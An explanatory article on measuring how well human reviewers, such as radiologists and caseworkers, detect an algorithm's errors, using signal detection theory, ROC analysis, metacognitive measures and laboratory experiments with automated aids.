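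Multi-reader, multi-case analysis tests whether assistance would raise the average AUC for readers like these on cases like these. Like the regression model, it allows for variation among both readers and cases. Some readers also gain more from the AI than others, and a set of cases on which the AI is unusually helpful would inflate its measured benefit for every reader.

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method works by leaving out one case at a time. For each reader and condition, the analyst computes the AUC from all N cases, then again without case k, and combines the two into a "pseudo-value" for that case:

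pseudo-value = N × (AUC from all cases) − (N − 1) × (AUC without case k)

If a reader's AUC is 0.800 on 100 cases and rises to 0.802 without one of them, that case has a pseudo-value of 0.60, which is low because the reader handled it badly. An analysis of variance then compares the pseudo-values with and without AI, treating both readers and cases as random samples from larger populations. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* uses this method to compare cardiologists' readings with and without AI.

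The Obuchowski-Rockette method analyses the AUCs themselves and allows their errors to be correlated. With J readers, the test statistic is

MS(condition) / [MS(condition × reader) + J × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The numerator is large when the average AUC differs between the conditions. The first term in the denominator is large when the AI helps some readers much more than others. Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and Cov₃ is the covariance when one reads with the AI and the other without it. The difference between them, set to zero if negative, represents chance variation from the shared cases, which can be reduced by adding cases but not by adding readers. Analysts often estimate the covariances by leaving out one case at a time, as in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, and the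 two methods then give the same test statistic. Stephen Hillis, who worked out the connection, also improved the calculation of the degrees of freedom.

Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 US physicians look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 images, 250 of which contained one. Each physician read all the images with and without AI, at least 28 days apart, and gave confidence scores from 1 to 10. (Some of the authors work for the company that makes the software.)

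| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Abnormal findings reported | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Normal images correctly cleared | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Time per image | 40 s | 23 s |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUC runs from 0.185 to 0.253. With the abnormality as the signal, the average rates also imply a rise in d′, from about 0.97 to 2.37, and a fall in c from 0.38, a bias toward "normal", to about zero. The published areas are only slightly larger than the 0.67 and 0.88 obtained by joining a single point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines. The confidence scores may therefore have added little, perhaps because readers scored the abnormalities they reported and not those they ruled out.

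A large gain in AUC doesn't show that the readers were good at catching the AI's mistakes. The AI agreed with the reference standard in 88% of cases, so a physician who copied every output would also have improved greatly. When the AI missed an abnormality, readers corrected it 30% of the time. When it reported one that wasn't there, they corrected it 23% to 30% of the time (the paper gives several figures). In error coding, their hit rate was only about a quarter.

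The study doesn't report how often readers rejected correct outputs, but we can estimate it roughly. With the AI's help, readers were right on about 88% of images, no more often than the AI alone. If the two percentages are comparable, readers must have changed about as many correct outputs to wrong ones as they fixed wrong outputs, with each group making up 3% of all images. That implies a d′ of a little over 1 and a c of about 1.2 for detecting the AI's errors, which is a strong bias toward accepting its outputs.

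A rise in AUC is most informative when hits and false alarms go up together. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers found more strokes with AI (90.6% instead of 74.6%) but correctly cleared fewer of the other cases (84.0% instead of 88.8%). Based on these figures alone, the readers might only have become more willing to report a stroke. But their average AUC also rose, from 0.848 to 0.927, so they discriminated better too. The reader with the lowest unassisted AUC gained the most, from 0.791 to 0.951.

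### Skill and preference among radiologists

Most workplaces don't collect ratings, so each reviewer provides only one point on the ROC plot. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) recommends fitting a summary ROC curve through many readers' points, as researchers do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. A reader's position along the curve reflects how aggressive or risk-averse that reader is. The curve describes the group well, but individual readers may also differ in how well they discriminate.

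*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separates skill from caution using only the differences between readers. It studies chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. The main sample has about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. The signal is pneumonia, and diagnosing it corresponds to rejecting an output.

Patients diagnosed with pneumonia usually got antibiotics, after which it was often impossible to tell whether they had really had it. The records therefore don't show which diagnoses were false alarms, but they do show misses, because patients sent home with untreated pneumonia tended to come back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days. For each radiologist, they had a diagnosis rate and a miss rate, both as shares of all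 that radiologist's patients.

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients. The first diagnoses 90 and misses 5, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 15. If they were equally skilled, the second would have missed fewer by diagnosing more, so the second must be less skilled. A radiologist who makes 10 fewer diagnoses than another but has 20 more misses is also less skilled, since 10 extra diagnoses can prevent at most 10 misses. Along any single ROC curve, each additional diagnosis reduces the number of misses by between 0 and 1.

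In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, so they can't all have been on the same ROC curve. After adjustment for differences between patients, the diagnosis rate was 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 12.3% at the 90th, and the miss rate went from 0.2% to 1.8%.

This comparison requires radiologists to see similar patients, because a radiologist with sicker patients would have more diagnoses and more misses at any level of skill. Emergency departments usually give each X-ray to whoever is on duty, so Chan and colleagues assumed that assignment was as good as random at a given place and time. They checked this against 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders, and found small imbalances in the full sample. In the 44 of 104 hospital units where the radiologists' patients did not differ detectably in age, the other characteristics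 were also well balanced, and the link between diagnoses and misses was even stronger.

To put numbers on skill and preference, they had to assume more:

- The patient's true condition and the radiologist's impression of it follow a joint normal distribution, which fixes the shape of the ROC curves.
- Radiologists know their own skill and choose the threshold that best serves their preferences.
- About a third of the patients had no real chance of pneumonia, and every radiologist could see this. (Some X-rays were for broken ribs.)
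- A small share of patients developed pneumonia only after the first visit, so their return doesn't count against the radiologist.

On these assumptions, the average radiologist's impression had a correlation of 0.85 with the patient's true condition, compared with 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and this ratio ranged from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. If all radiologists had equal skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had the same preferences, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, without significantly changing the variation in miss rates.

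The less skilled radiologists mostly had lower thresholds, which makes sense when misses are very harmful, because a radiologist who can't be sure that a patient is healthy has good reason to treat. For the same reason, Reviewer B's best threshold was lower than A's when misses were very harmful. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* found a similar pattern among only six examiners looking for malignant tumours. The two with the lowest d′ (0.97 and 0.83) were also the only two who leaned toward calling a tumour malignant.

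Managers who respond to large differences in rejection rates by imposing a common standard may make outcomes worse. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a single threshold for all radiologists had this effect because it stopped the less skilled from compensating for their uncertainty. Tailoring the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only a little, and improving skill helped much more. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their impressions closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis, though this is an upper bound because it assumes their errors are independent.

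"Preference" here covers any departure from the best threshold, so a radiologist who overestimates their own skill can produce the same record as one who cares less about misses. "Skill" also includes effort and how clearly the radiologist reports the findings to the treating doctor. More skilled radiologists spent more time on their reports and used fewer words.

A benefits office could use the simplest part of this method if it assigned flags to caseworkers at random. If one caseworker dismisses more flags than another but also draws more complaints from honest claimants whose flags were confirmed, that caseworker is probably worse at telling honest claimants from dishonest ones. The office wouldn't need to investigate the dismissed flags or hear about every wrongly confirmed one, provided wronged claimants were equally likely to complain whichever caseworker they got. But it would need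 many cases per caseworker, since a small difference in complaints could easily be chance.

### Knowing when one's own judgment is right

Reviewers can be good at spotting errors but have little idea which of their own decisions to trust. Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Measuring it takes a second kind of ROC curve, often called a type 2 curve, which compares correct decisions with mistaken ones instead of wrong outputs with right ones. If we ignore whether Reviewer A accepted or rejected and look only at how sure A was, the ratings become:

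| A's confidence | Correct decisions | Mistakes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 619 | 18 | 97% |
| Probably | 198 | 31 | 86% |
| Possibly | 88 | 46 | 66% |

The area under A's type 2 curve is 0.78, the probability that A was more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen mistake, again counting ties as half. The 134 decisions marked "possibly" contain 46 of A's 95 mistakes, so a second reviewer could find almost half of the mistakes by looking at 13% of the outputs.

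The type 2 area depends partly on how well the reviewer does the main task, because stronger evidence leads to better decisions and better-placed confidence. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed meta-d′ to allow for this. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the reviewer based those ratings on all the evidence behind the decisions. Because the two measures are on the same scale, an analyst can divide meta-d′ by d′. For A the ratio is 1, since A's invented ratings come from the same evidence as A's decisions. If A had chosen between "certainly", "probably" and "possibly" by rolling a die, d′ would still be 1.64 but meta-d′ would be 0.

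The connection with error detection is close when reviewers form their own answer before they see the algorithm's. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is clear and the algorithm marks a tumour. Only one of them can be right, so the algorithm is wrong exactly when the radiologist is right. Among disagreements like this, the two curves measure the same ability. When the radiologist and the algorithm agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so high confidence in one's own answer is a reason to accept the output.

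*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that whether a person and an algorithm can together outperform each working alone depends on at least one's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. Average accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't show whose answer to trust in a particular case.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate the value of good confidence ratings. In their model, a statistical rule follows whichever partner is more likely to be right, given how confident each one is. They measure metacognitive sensitivity by d, the difference between average confidence in correct answers and in mistaken ones, in standard deviations on a transformed scale. The type 2 area is Φ(d/√2), which has the same form as the formula for the ordinary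 AUC, but the two areas measure different abilities.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and equally confident about every case. One person is right 70% of the time and has a type 2 area of 0.86. Another is right 78% of the time, with a type 2 area of only 0.64. Putting these figures into Li and Steyvers's formula gives a joint accuracy of 86% with the first person and 82% with the second. The less accurate person is the better partner, because the rule can tell when to ignore that person. (The example assumes that the AI is as accurate on the cases the person finds hard as on the rest. If both struggle with the same cases, the gain is smaller.)

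Li and Steyvers then tested the model on an existing set of distorted photographs that people and 20 versions of image-recognition software had classified. The predicted joint accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy the rule achieved. At a given level of individual accuracy, joint accuracy was higher when the person's or the software's confidence was more informative. The rule made the final choice in these tests, so they show what a pair could achieve. People who see an AI's answer may use their own confidence less well than the rule does.

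Evidence on how AI help affects metacognitive sensitivity is limited. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, the average meta-d′ was 0.13 for people with AI guidance and 0.09 for people with human guidance, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Both values are very low, but meta-d′ can be low because the task is hard or because self-knowledge is poor, so interpreting them requires d′ as well. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured type 2 areas in an experiment with 704 people and found an average of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, with no significant difference across its five conditions. But the test seems to have had only six questions, and about 300 people were left out of this comparison because they got every question right or every question wrong, which leaves the area undefined. With so few answers per person, a moderate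 effect could easily have gone undetected.

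## How the algorithm's recommendation changes the reviewer's criterion

Suppose an algorithm marks each of 1,000 scans "tumour" or "clear", and half of the patients have a tumour. The algorithm has a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer, so it correctly marks 84.1% of the scans in each group and gets 159 wrong in total. A radiologist sees the scan and the algorithm's mark, then accepts the output by giving the same answer or rejects it by giving the other.

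### Finding tumours and finding errors

Case coding treats the condition in the case as the signal, and error coding treats the algorithm's mistake as the signal. Radiologist P is too busy to look at the scans and copies all of the algorithm's marks. Under case coding, where the signal is a tumour, P has a hit rate of 0.84, a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and a d′ of 2, all of which come from the algorithm. Under error coding, P has rejected none of the 159 wrong outputs and none of the 841 right ones, and so has shown no ability to tell them apart.

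P has two colleagues, Q and R, who do look at the scans. Without the algorithm, Q has a d′ of 1.5 and R has a d′ of 1. With the algorithm, both give its marks some weight.

| Radiologist | Wrong outputs rejected (of 159) | Right outputs rejected (of 841) | Final answers right | Case-coded d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 2.00 |
| Q | 89 | 74 | 85.6% | 2.12 |
| R | 73 | 114 | 80.0% | 1.68 |

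Q catches more than half of the algorithm's errors but scores barely higher than P. R catches almost half and scores well below P. Case coding gives the right ranking for a patient who wants a correct diagnosis, because R does make the results worse. But a hospital that used case coding to judge how well its radiologists review would credit P for work P didn't do. Much of the AUC gain in the fetal ultrasound study may have been unearned credit of this kind.

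The case-coded criterion is just as easy to misread. In the word-theme experiment by Benk and Miller, the AI was right 70% of the time. The baseline criterion in their statistical model was 1.16, a strong lean toward "no theme", and it was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received recommendations. Benk and Miller interpret this as a lower standard of evidence, but occasionally copying the AI could also lower the criterion. If a participant with a c of 1.16 and a d′ of 1 copies the AI on one set in ten, and the AI is equally accurate on sets with and without the theme, c falls to 0.99 and d′ only to 0.92, even though the participant judges the other nine sets exactly as before. Participants in another group explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of unaided participants. This result fits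 the copying explanation too, because they had no recommendations to copy.

### One threshold after "yes" and another after "no"

In 1985, D. E. Robinson and R. D. Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the usual account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no answers. In this model, the algorithm answers first, and the person then compares their own evidence of the condition with a threshold that depends on that answer. The threshold is c_yes after a "yes" and c_no after a "no", and the person says that the condition is present if the evidence exceeds it.

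A reviewer who gives the algorithm some credence sets c_yes lower than c_no. For Q and R, c_yes is −0.6 and c_no is 0.6. A reviewer with equal thresholds ignores the algorithm, and one whose thresholds are extremely far apart copies it, as P does.

The final hit rate combines the tumours that the algorithm marked and those that it missed. If H_alg and F_alg are the algorithm's own case-coded rates and d′ is the person's unaided sensitivity, then

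Final hit rate = H_alg × Φ(d′/2 − c_yes) + (1 − H_alg) × Φ(d′/2 − c_no)

Final false-alarm rate = F_alg × Φ(−d′/2 − c_yes) + (1 − F_alg) × Φ(−d′/2 − c_no)

For Q these come to 0.856 and 0.144, which give the d′ of 2.12 in the table.

To see what the model implies for error detection, take only the scans that the algorithm marked "tumour". The output is wrong if there is no tumour, and the radiologist rejects it when the evidence falls below c_yes. Scans without a tumour give evidence that averages −d′/2, and scans with one give evidence that averages +d′/2. In error coding, therefore,

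H = Φ(d′/2 + c_yes)

F = Φ(−d′/2 + c_yes)

Putting these into the usual formulas gives a sensitivity of d′ and a criterion of −c_yes. On scans marked "clear", the output is wrong if there is a tumour, and the radiologist rejects it when the evidence exceeds c_no. This gives

H = Φ(d′/2 − c_no)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c_no)

so the sensitivity is again d′, and the criterion is c_no. Q therefore has an error-coded d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.6 after either mark. The error-coded d′ matches Q's unaided d′, as it should, since Q has only the scan to go on when deciding whether the algorithm is wrong.

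This result assumes that, among patients who have a tumour and separately among those who don't, Q's evidence is unrelated to the algorithm's mark. It also assumes that Q looks equally hard after either mark. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, cite an experiment suggesting that people may discriminate differently depending on whether there has been an alarm, perhaps because it makes them look more carefully. It is therefore safer to compute d′ separately for each recommendation.

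The criterion can also differ between the two recommendations. A radiologist whose threshold is −1.0 after "tumour" and 0.2 after "clear" has error-coded c values of 1.0 and 0.2, respectively. The average of the error-coded values, 0.6, measures the radiologist's bias toward agreeing with the algorithm. The average of the original thresholds, −0.4, measures a bias toward finding tumours regardless of the algorithm's recommendation.

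In the benefits office, caseworkers see only claims the program has flagged, so the office can estimate their criterion for flagged claims (c_yes) but not for cleared ones (c_no). A caseworker who confirms nearly every flag may trust the program, or may think most claimants cheat. To find out which, the office would have to mix in some claims the program had cleared and show the caseworker whether each claim was flagged or cleared.

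Some studies use error coding only for cases where the person and the algorithm disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the framework of Langer and colleagues, leaves out every case in which the person's own answer already matched the AI's. It also counts following correct advice as a hit, so the sign of its c must be reversed for comparison with the values here. Suppose Q first forms an answer with a neutral threshold, then sees the mark and applies the thresholds of ∓0.6. Over all 1,000 scans, Q has an error-coded d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.6, which is a lean toward approval. Over the disagreements alone, d′ is 0.87 and c is −0.16, a slight lean toward rejection, because the analysis drops the outputs that Q accepted because they matched Q's first answer. A study can therefore find that people resist advice they disagree with even if they approve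 most outputs.

### Splitting the results by whether the advice was right

Comparing how people do when the AI's advice is correct and when it is wrong by computing a case-coded d′ for each group of cases gives misleading results.

When the advice is correct, every scan with a tumour carries the mark "tumour" and every scan without one carries the mark "clear". The hit rate then depends only on c_yes and the false-alarm rate only on c_no, so

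d′ with correct advice = (d′/2 − c_yes) − (−d′/2 − c_no) = d′ + (c_no − c_yes)

When the advice is wrong, the marks are the other way round, and

d′ with wrong advice = (d′/2 − c_no) − (−d′/2 − c_yes) = d′ − (c_no − c_yes)

For Q, the values are 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 with correct advice and 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 with wrong advice. Q saw every scan equally well and never moved either threshold, but a researcher might conclude from these values that wrong advice almost destroyed Q's ability to see tumours. R's values are 2.2 and −0.2, as if wrong advice made R mistake healthy tissue for tumours and vice versa.

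The case-coded c does not measure a lean toward the algorithm. For Q and R it is 0 in both groups of scans, which looks like no bias at all. Among the scans with correct advice, following the advice is the same as being right, so the analysis counts a lean toward the algorithm as skill. Among the scans with wrong advice, it counts the same lean as a lack of skill.

If a paper has published the two values and the model holds, a reader can average them to get the person's own d′ and halve their difference to get c_no − c_yes. For Q, the values are 2.7 and 0.3, so d′ is 1.5 and c_no − c_yes is 1.2.

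Accuracy alone can be similarly misleading when the quality of the advice changes. The physicians' accuracy on heart sounds fell from 81% to 58% as the share of correct advice fell from 90% to zero. A reviewer who accepted 84% of correct advice and rejected 58% of wrong advice throughout would show the same drop. The physicians may well have changed during the session, but we can't tell from those two accuracy figures.

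### How far to lean toward the algorithm

The best thresholds follow from the same reasoning as the optimal criterion without a recommendation. As Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain, we only have to replace the base rate of the condition with its probability given what the algorithm said. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to the article *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formulas for equal costs:

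β_yes = P(absent | "yes") / P(present | "yes")

c_yes = ln(β_yes) / d′

and the same for "no".

Among the scans marked "tumour", 84.1% show a tumour, so β_yes is 0.159/0.841, or 0.189, and its natural logarithm is −1.67. Because R has a d′ of 1, R's best threshold is also −1.67 after "tumour" and, by symmetry, 1.67 after "clear". In error coding, R's optimal c is 1.67 after either mark. The formula for the optimal criterion also gives 1.67 for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and an error rate of 15.9%.

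| R's thresholds | Wrong outputs rejected (of 159) | Right outputs rejected (of 841) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (ignores the algorithm) | 110 | 260 | 69.1% |
| −0.6 and 0.6 | 73 | 114 | 80.0% |
| −1.67 and 1.67 (best) | 19 | 13 | 84.8% |
| Copies the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

At the best thresholds, R catches only 12% of the errors and approves 968 of the 1,000 outputs. R is making the best possible use of weak evidence, though a manager would probably suspect rubber-stamping. Reviewing the outputs this way improves accuracy by less than one percentage point over copying them all. If R rejected more outputs to catch more errors, the final answers would be less accurate.

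Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that a person and a yes-or-no aid can achieve together. With R's figures it is about 2.06, compared with 2 for the algorithm alone. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. For example, a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If R's d′ rose to 2, the best thresholds would be ∓0.83, R would catch 57% of the errors, and 90.3% of the final answers would be right. Training R would therefore help far more than asking R to be more sceptical.

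Meyer and Kuchar also describe trust as the ratio of the gap between a person's two thresholds to the best gap. They measure the gap in ln β, but for one person the ratio is the same. At thresholds of ∓0.6, R's ratio is 0.36, so R trusts the algorithm too little, and the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. A skilled person who trusts a poor aid too much can also do worse than with no aid. In experiments, people often set the gap too small when the aid is good.

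Douer and Meyer use this kind of calculation to measure how much the person contributes to the outcome. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the person's final answers that remains once we know the algorithm's answers. It is 0 for someone who copies the algorithm and 1 for someone whose answers are unrelated to the algorithm's. R's share is about 0.20 at the best thresholds and 0.70 at thresholds of ∓0.6, so R could contribute much more to the decisions, but only by making more errors. They conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure a meaningful contribution when the system is far more capable than the person.

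All this assumes that missing a tumour is no worse than a false diagnosis. If missing one is ten times as bad, both thresholds fall by ln(10)/d′, which for R is 2.30. R's best thresholds are then −3.97 after "tumour" and −0.63 after "clear", so R should accept almost every "tumour" but overturn more than half of the "clear" marks. This would catch 69 of the 79 tumours that the algorithm missed, but would also give false diagnoses to 233 of the 421 patients it had correctly cleared. In error coding, the optimal c is 3.97 after "tumour" and −0.63 after "clear", so we couldn't tell from a single c whether R approves too readily.

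The reviewer's best threshold also depends on how readily the algorithm raises an alarm. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the aid is biased toward sounding the alarm (c = −0.3), and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best threshold is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence. Silence moves the threshold further than an alarm does because, when an aid goes off easily, its silence is more informative than its alarms.

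Some of the loss comes from reducing the algorithm's evidence to yes or no. If R could see the full scale of that evidence and weigh it perfectly, the combined d′ would be √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and about 86.8% of the final answers would be right. R could then concentrate on the doubtful outputs. When the algorithm gives a 95% chance of a tumour, R's best error-coded c is 2.94, and R should almost never reject the output. At 60%, the best c is 0.41, and R would catch about 54% of the errors.

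### When person and algorithm find the same cases hard

A blurred scan or an unusual tumour may mislead both the algorithm and the radiologist. Suppose that R's evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the algorithm's, both among scans with a tumour and among scans without one. R's evidence still averages 0.5 across all scans with a tumour, but it averages 0.64 for the tumours the algorithm found and −0.26 for those it missed, so the missed tumours look more like healthy tissue to R as well.

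Suppose R reads all the scans with a neutral threshold and never sees the algorithm's marks. We then compare R's answers with the marks and count each disagreement as a rejection. If the two sources of evidence were independent, R would reject 69% of the wrong outputs and 31% of the right ones, giving a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. With the correlation, R rejects only 39% of the wrong outputs and 25% of the right ones, so R's error-coded d′ is 0.38 and c is 0.48. R appears to be a poor reviewer who leans toward approval, even though the marks had no influence on R's answers.

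With this correlation, and if both kinds of error were equally bad, R's best policy would be to accept every output, because the mark on a scan would be more likely to be right than wrong however odd the scan looked to R. Meyer and Kuchar warn that this probably makes their figures for the benefit of an aid too high.

Shared difficulty seems to be common. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of deepfakes, the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse happened in 13%. People working without advice were therefore right in about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but only 57% of those that it got wrong. This corresponds to an error-coded d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.2. (These are averages over very different tasks, so the figures for any one task could be quite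 different.)

Most studies of overlapping errors report the correlation between whether the person is right and whether the model is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), whose evaluation covered topics including deceptive alignment and bias, found a correlation of 0.41 between panels of three people and a language model, compared with 0.60 between two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested the detection of synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

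The seemingly low correlations between people and models don't establish that people would be useful reviewers. In the example of R and the algorithm, the correlation between their right answers is only 0.29, but their evidence correlates at 0.5 and review is worthless when both kinds of error are equally bad. The effect of overlap depends on how accurate each of them is. In the first of these studies, the panels and the model were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, and someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on more than 78% of the questions.

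Researchers were studying the correlation between human and machine failures well before the present generation of AI. It was central to the case study of cancer detection on X-ray films in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult in screening mammograms are also difficult for AI, and proposes that hospitals audit the errors of clinicians and models on the same cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, and that prompting the models to reason differently or to anticipate human mistakes did not reliably change this.

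Careless deference can also lower the error-coded d′ below the reviewer's own d′. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will produce different criteria after "yes" and "no", even if the person has no such pair of thresholds. One strategy they consider is tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree. If Q did this after judging every scan alone with a neutral threshold, Q's error-coded d′ would be 0.92 instead of 1.5, and c would be 0.75. Telling Q to be more sceptical of the algorithm might help in this case, but it would not help with blurred scans.

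The hospital can tell these explanations apart by having its radiologists read some of the scans without the algorithm's marks and counting each disagreement with the marks as a rejection, as in the example of R. If a radiologist's error-coded d′ is just as low without the marks as with them, the algorithm's errors are hard to see. If it is lower with the marks, the radiologist may be deferring at random or looking less carefully. The unmarked scans also provide a baseline for the criterion. If R's c is 0.48 without the marks and 1.08 with them, only the difference of 0.60 is a response to the recommendation.

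## Experiments with automated aids in detection tasks

Radiologist R relied too little on a good algorithm and was less accurate than the algorithm alone. Volunteers in laboratory experiments often do the same, although in other experiments people seem to follow an aid even when it is wrong. Nearly all of these experiments use case coding, where the signal is the thing to be found.

### Blue dots and orange dots

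In three experiments published in 2017, Bartlett and McCarley showed people squares of blue and orange pixels and asked which colour was dominant. The mix was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The aid had a d′ of 3, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time.

In the first experiment (40 people) and the third (36), the aid gave a colour and a number showing the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second (37 people), it gave only the colour. The third experiment also gave points for right answers and deducted points for wrong ones. All participants were from Flinders University in Australia. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five people whose unaided d′ was below 0.5, but this did not change the pattern of results.

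With orange as the signal, the aid raised the hit rate from about 82% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from about 14% to 9%. These average rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 without the aid and 2.6 with it. The average gain in d′ was 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. With the aid, people were right on about 90% of the images, but they would have been right on 93% if they had copied it. For every 100 images, they overturned about three more of the aid's right judgments than of its wrong ones.

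Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven rules for combining a person's judgment with the aid's. The middle column shows the d′ each rule would give a person whose own d′ is exactly 2. The last column shows how far the rule's predictions were from the participants' d′, averaged over all three experiments.

| Rule | d′ for a person with a d′ of 2 | Prediction minus result |
|---|---|---|
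| Add up both sources of evidence, weighted by their d′ | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Add up both sources with equal weight | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Use the best threshold after each answer from the aid | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Say "blue" only if person and aid both say "blue" | 3.1 | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.9 | +0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.4 | −0.27 |

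Only the rule of following the aid in 93% of disagreements came close, with a 95% interval for its error from −0.01 to 0.22. But the participants can't have been using this rule, because someone who defers that often leans much further toward the aid than they did. They also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong the evidence was, since they gained as much from an aid that gave only a colour.

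Bartlett and McCarley then fitted the contingent criterion model, which gives the person a separate threshold for each of the aid's two answers. The average thresholds were −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue". In error coding, these are leans toward approval of 0.54 and 0.60. The best lean for these participants was 1.19, about twice as large. (The paper's printed formula for c has a minus sign where it should have a plus, but its results follow the usual convention.) These figures come from a model that pools all the participants. The aid made only about seven mistakes in each person's 100 images, far too few to measure how well one individual detected them.

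Another model fitted just as well. It assumes that people judge the image themselves and, when they disagree with the aid, defer to it in a fixed share of cases, however sure they are. The fit was best when that share varied evenly across people, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it implausible that people would be so inconsistent with one another, and tentatively preferred the contingent criterion model. Their preference also fits an older finding, "sluggish beta", that people move their thresholds too little when base rates or payoffs change.

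Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested the two explanations against each other in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, people judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the task was harder for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which a person randomly either shifts the threshold or defers to the aid on each trial. Thresholds that shift too little therefore probably explain only part of people's inefficient use of the aid.

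Accuracy alone may not reveal such deference. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and thresholds of ∓0.6 starts copying a 93% accurate aid on one case in five, error-coded d′ falls from 2.00 to 1.77 and c rises from 0.60 to 0.82, but final accuracy stays at about 92.5%.

### Better aids, larger losses

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination, but the 60% aid did not. Yet compared with the best performance possible with each aid, people came closest with the 60% aid and fell far short with the other two.

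The contingent criterion model explains why. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 is equally likely to be shown a signal or no signal, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The table gives the share of final answers that are right.

| Aid's accuracy | Ignores the aid | Always uses thresholds of ∓0.6 | Copies the aid | Uses the best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
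| 85% | 84.1% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

Ignoring the 60% aid lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and ignoring the 96% aid lowers it by more than twelve. Someone who uses thresholds of ∓0.6 with every aid relies slightly too much on the worst one, is nearly ideal with the middle one, and loses three points with the best one. The loss grows if people don't rely more on an aid as it improves, even if they get no worse at using aids.

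The optimal reliance on the aid also increases as the person's own d′ falls, so people should trust the aid more on harder tasks. They seem to miss this too. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people worked with aids of varying reliability on tasks of varying difficulty, and their reliance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

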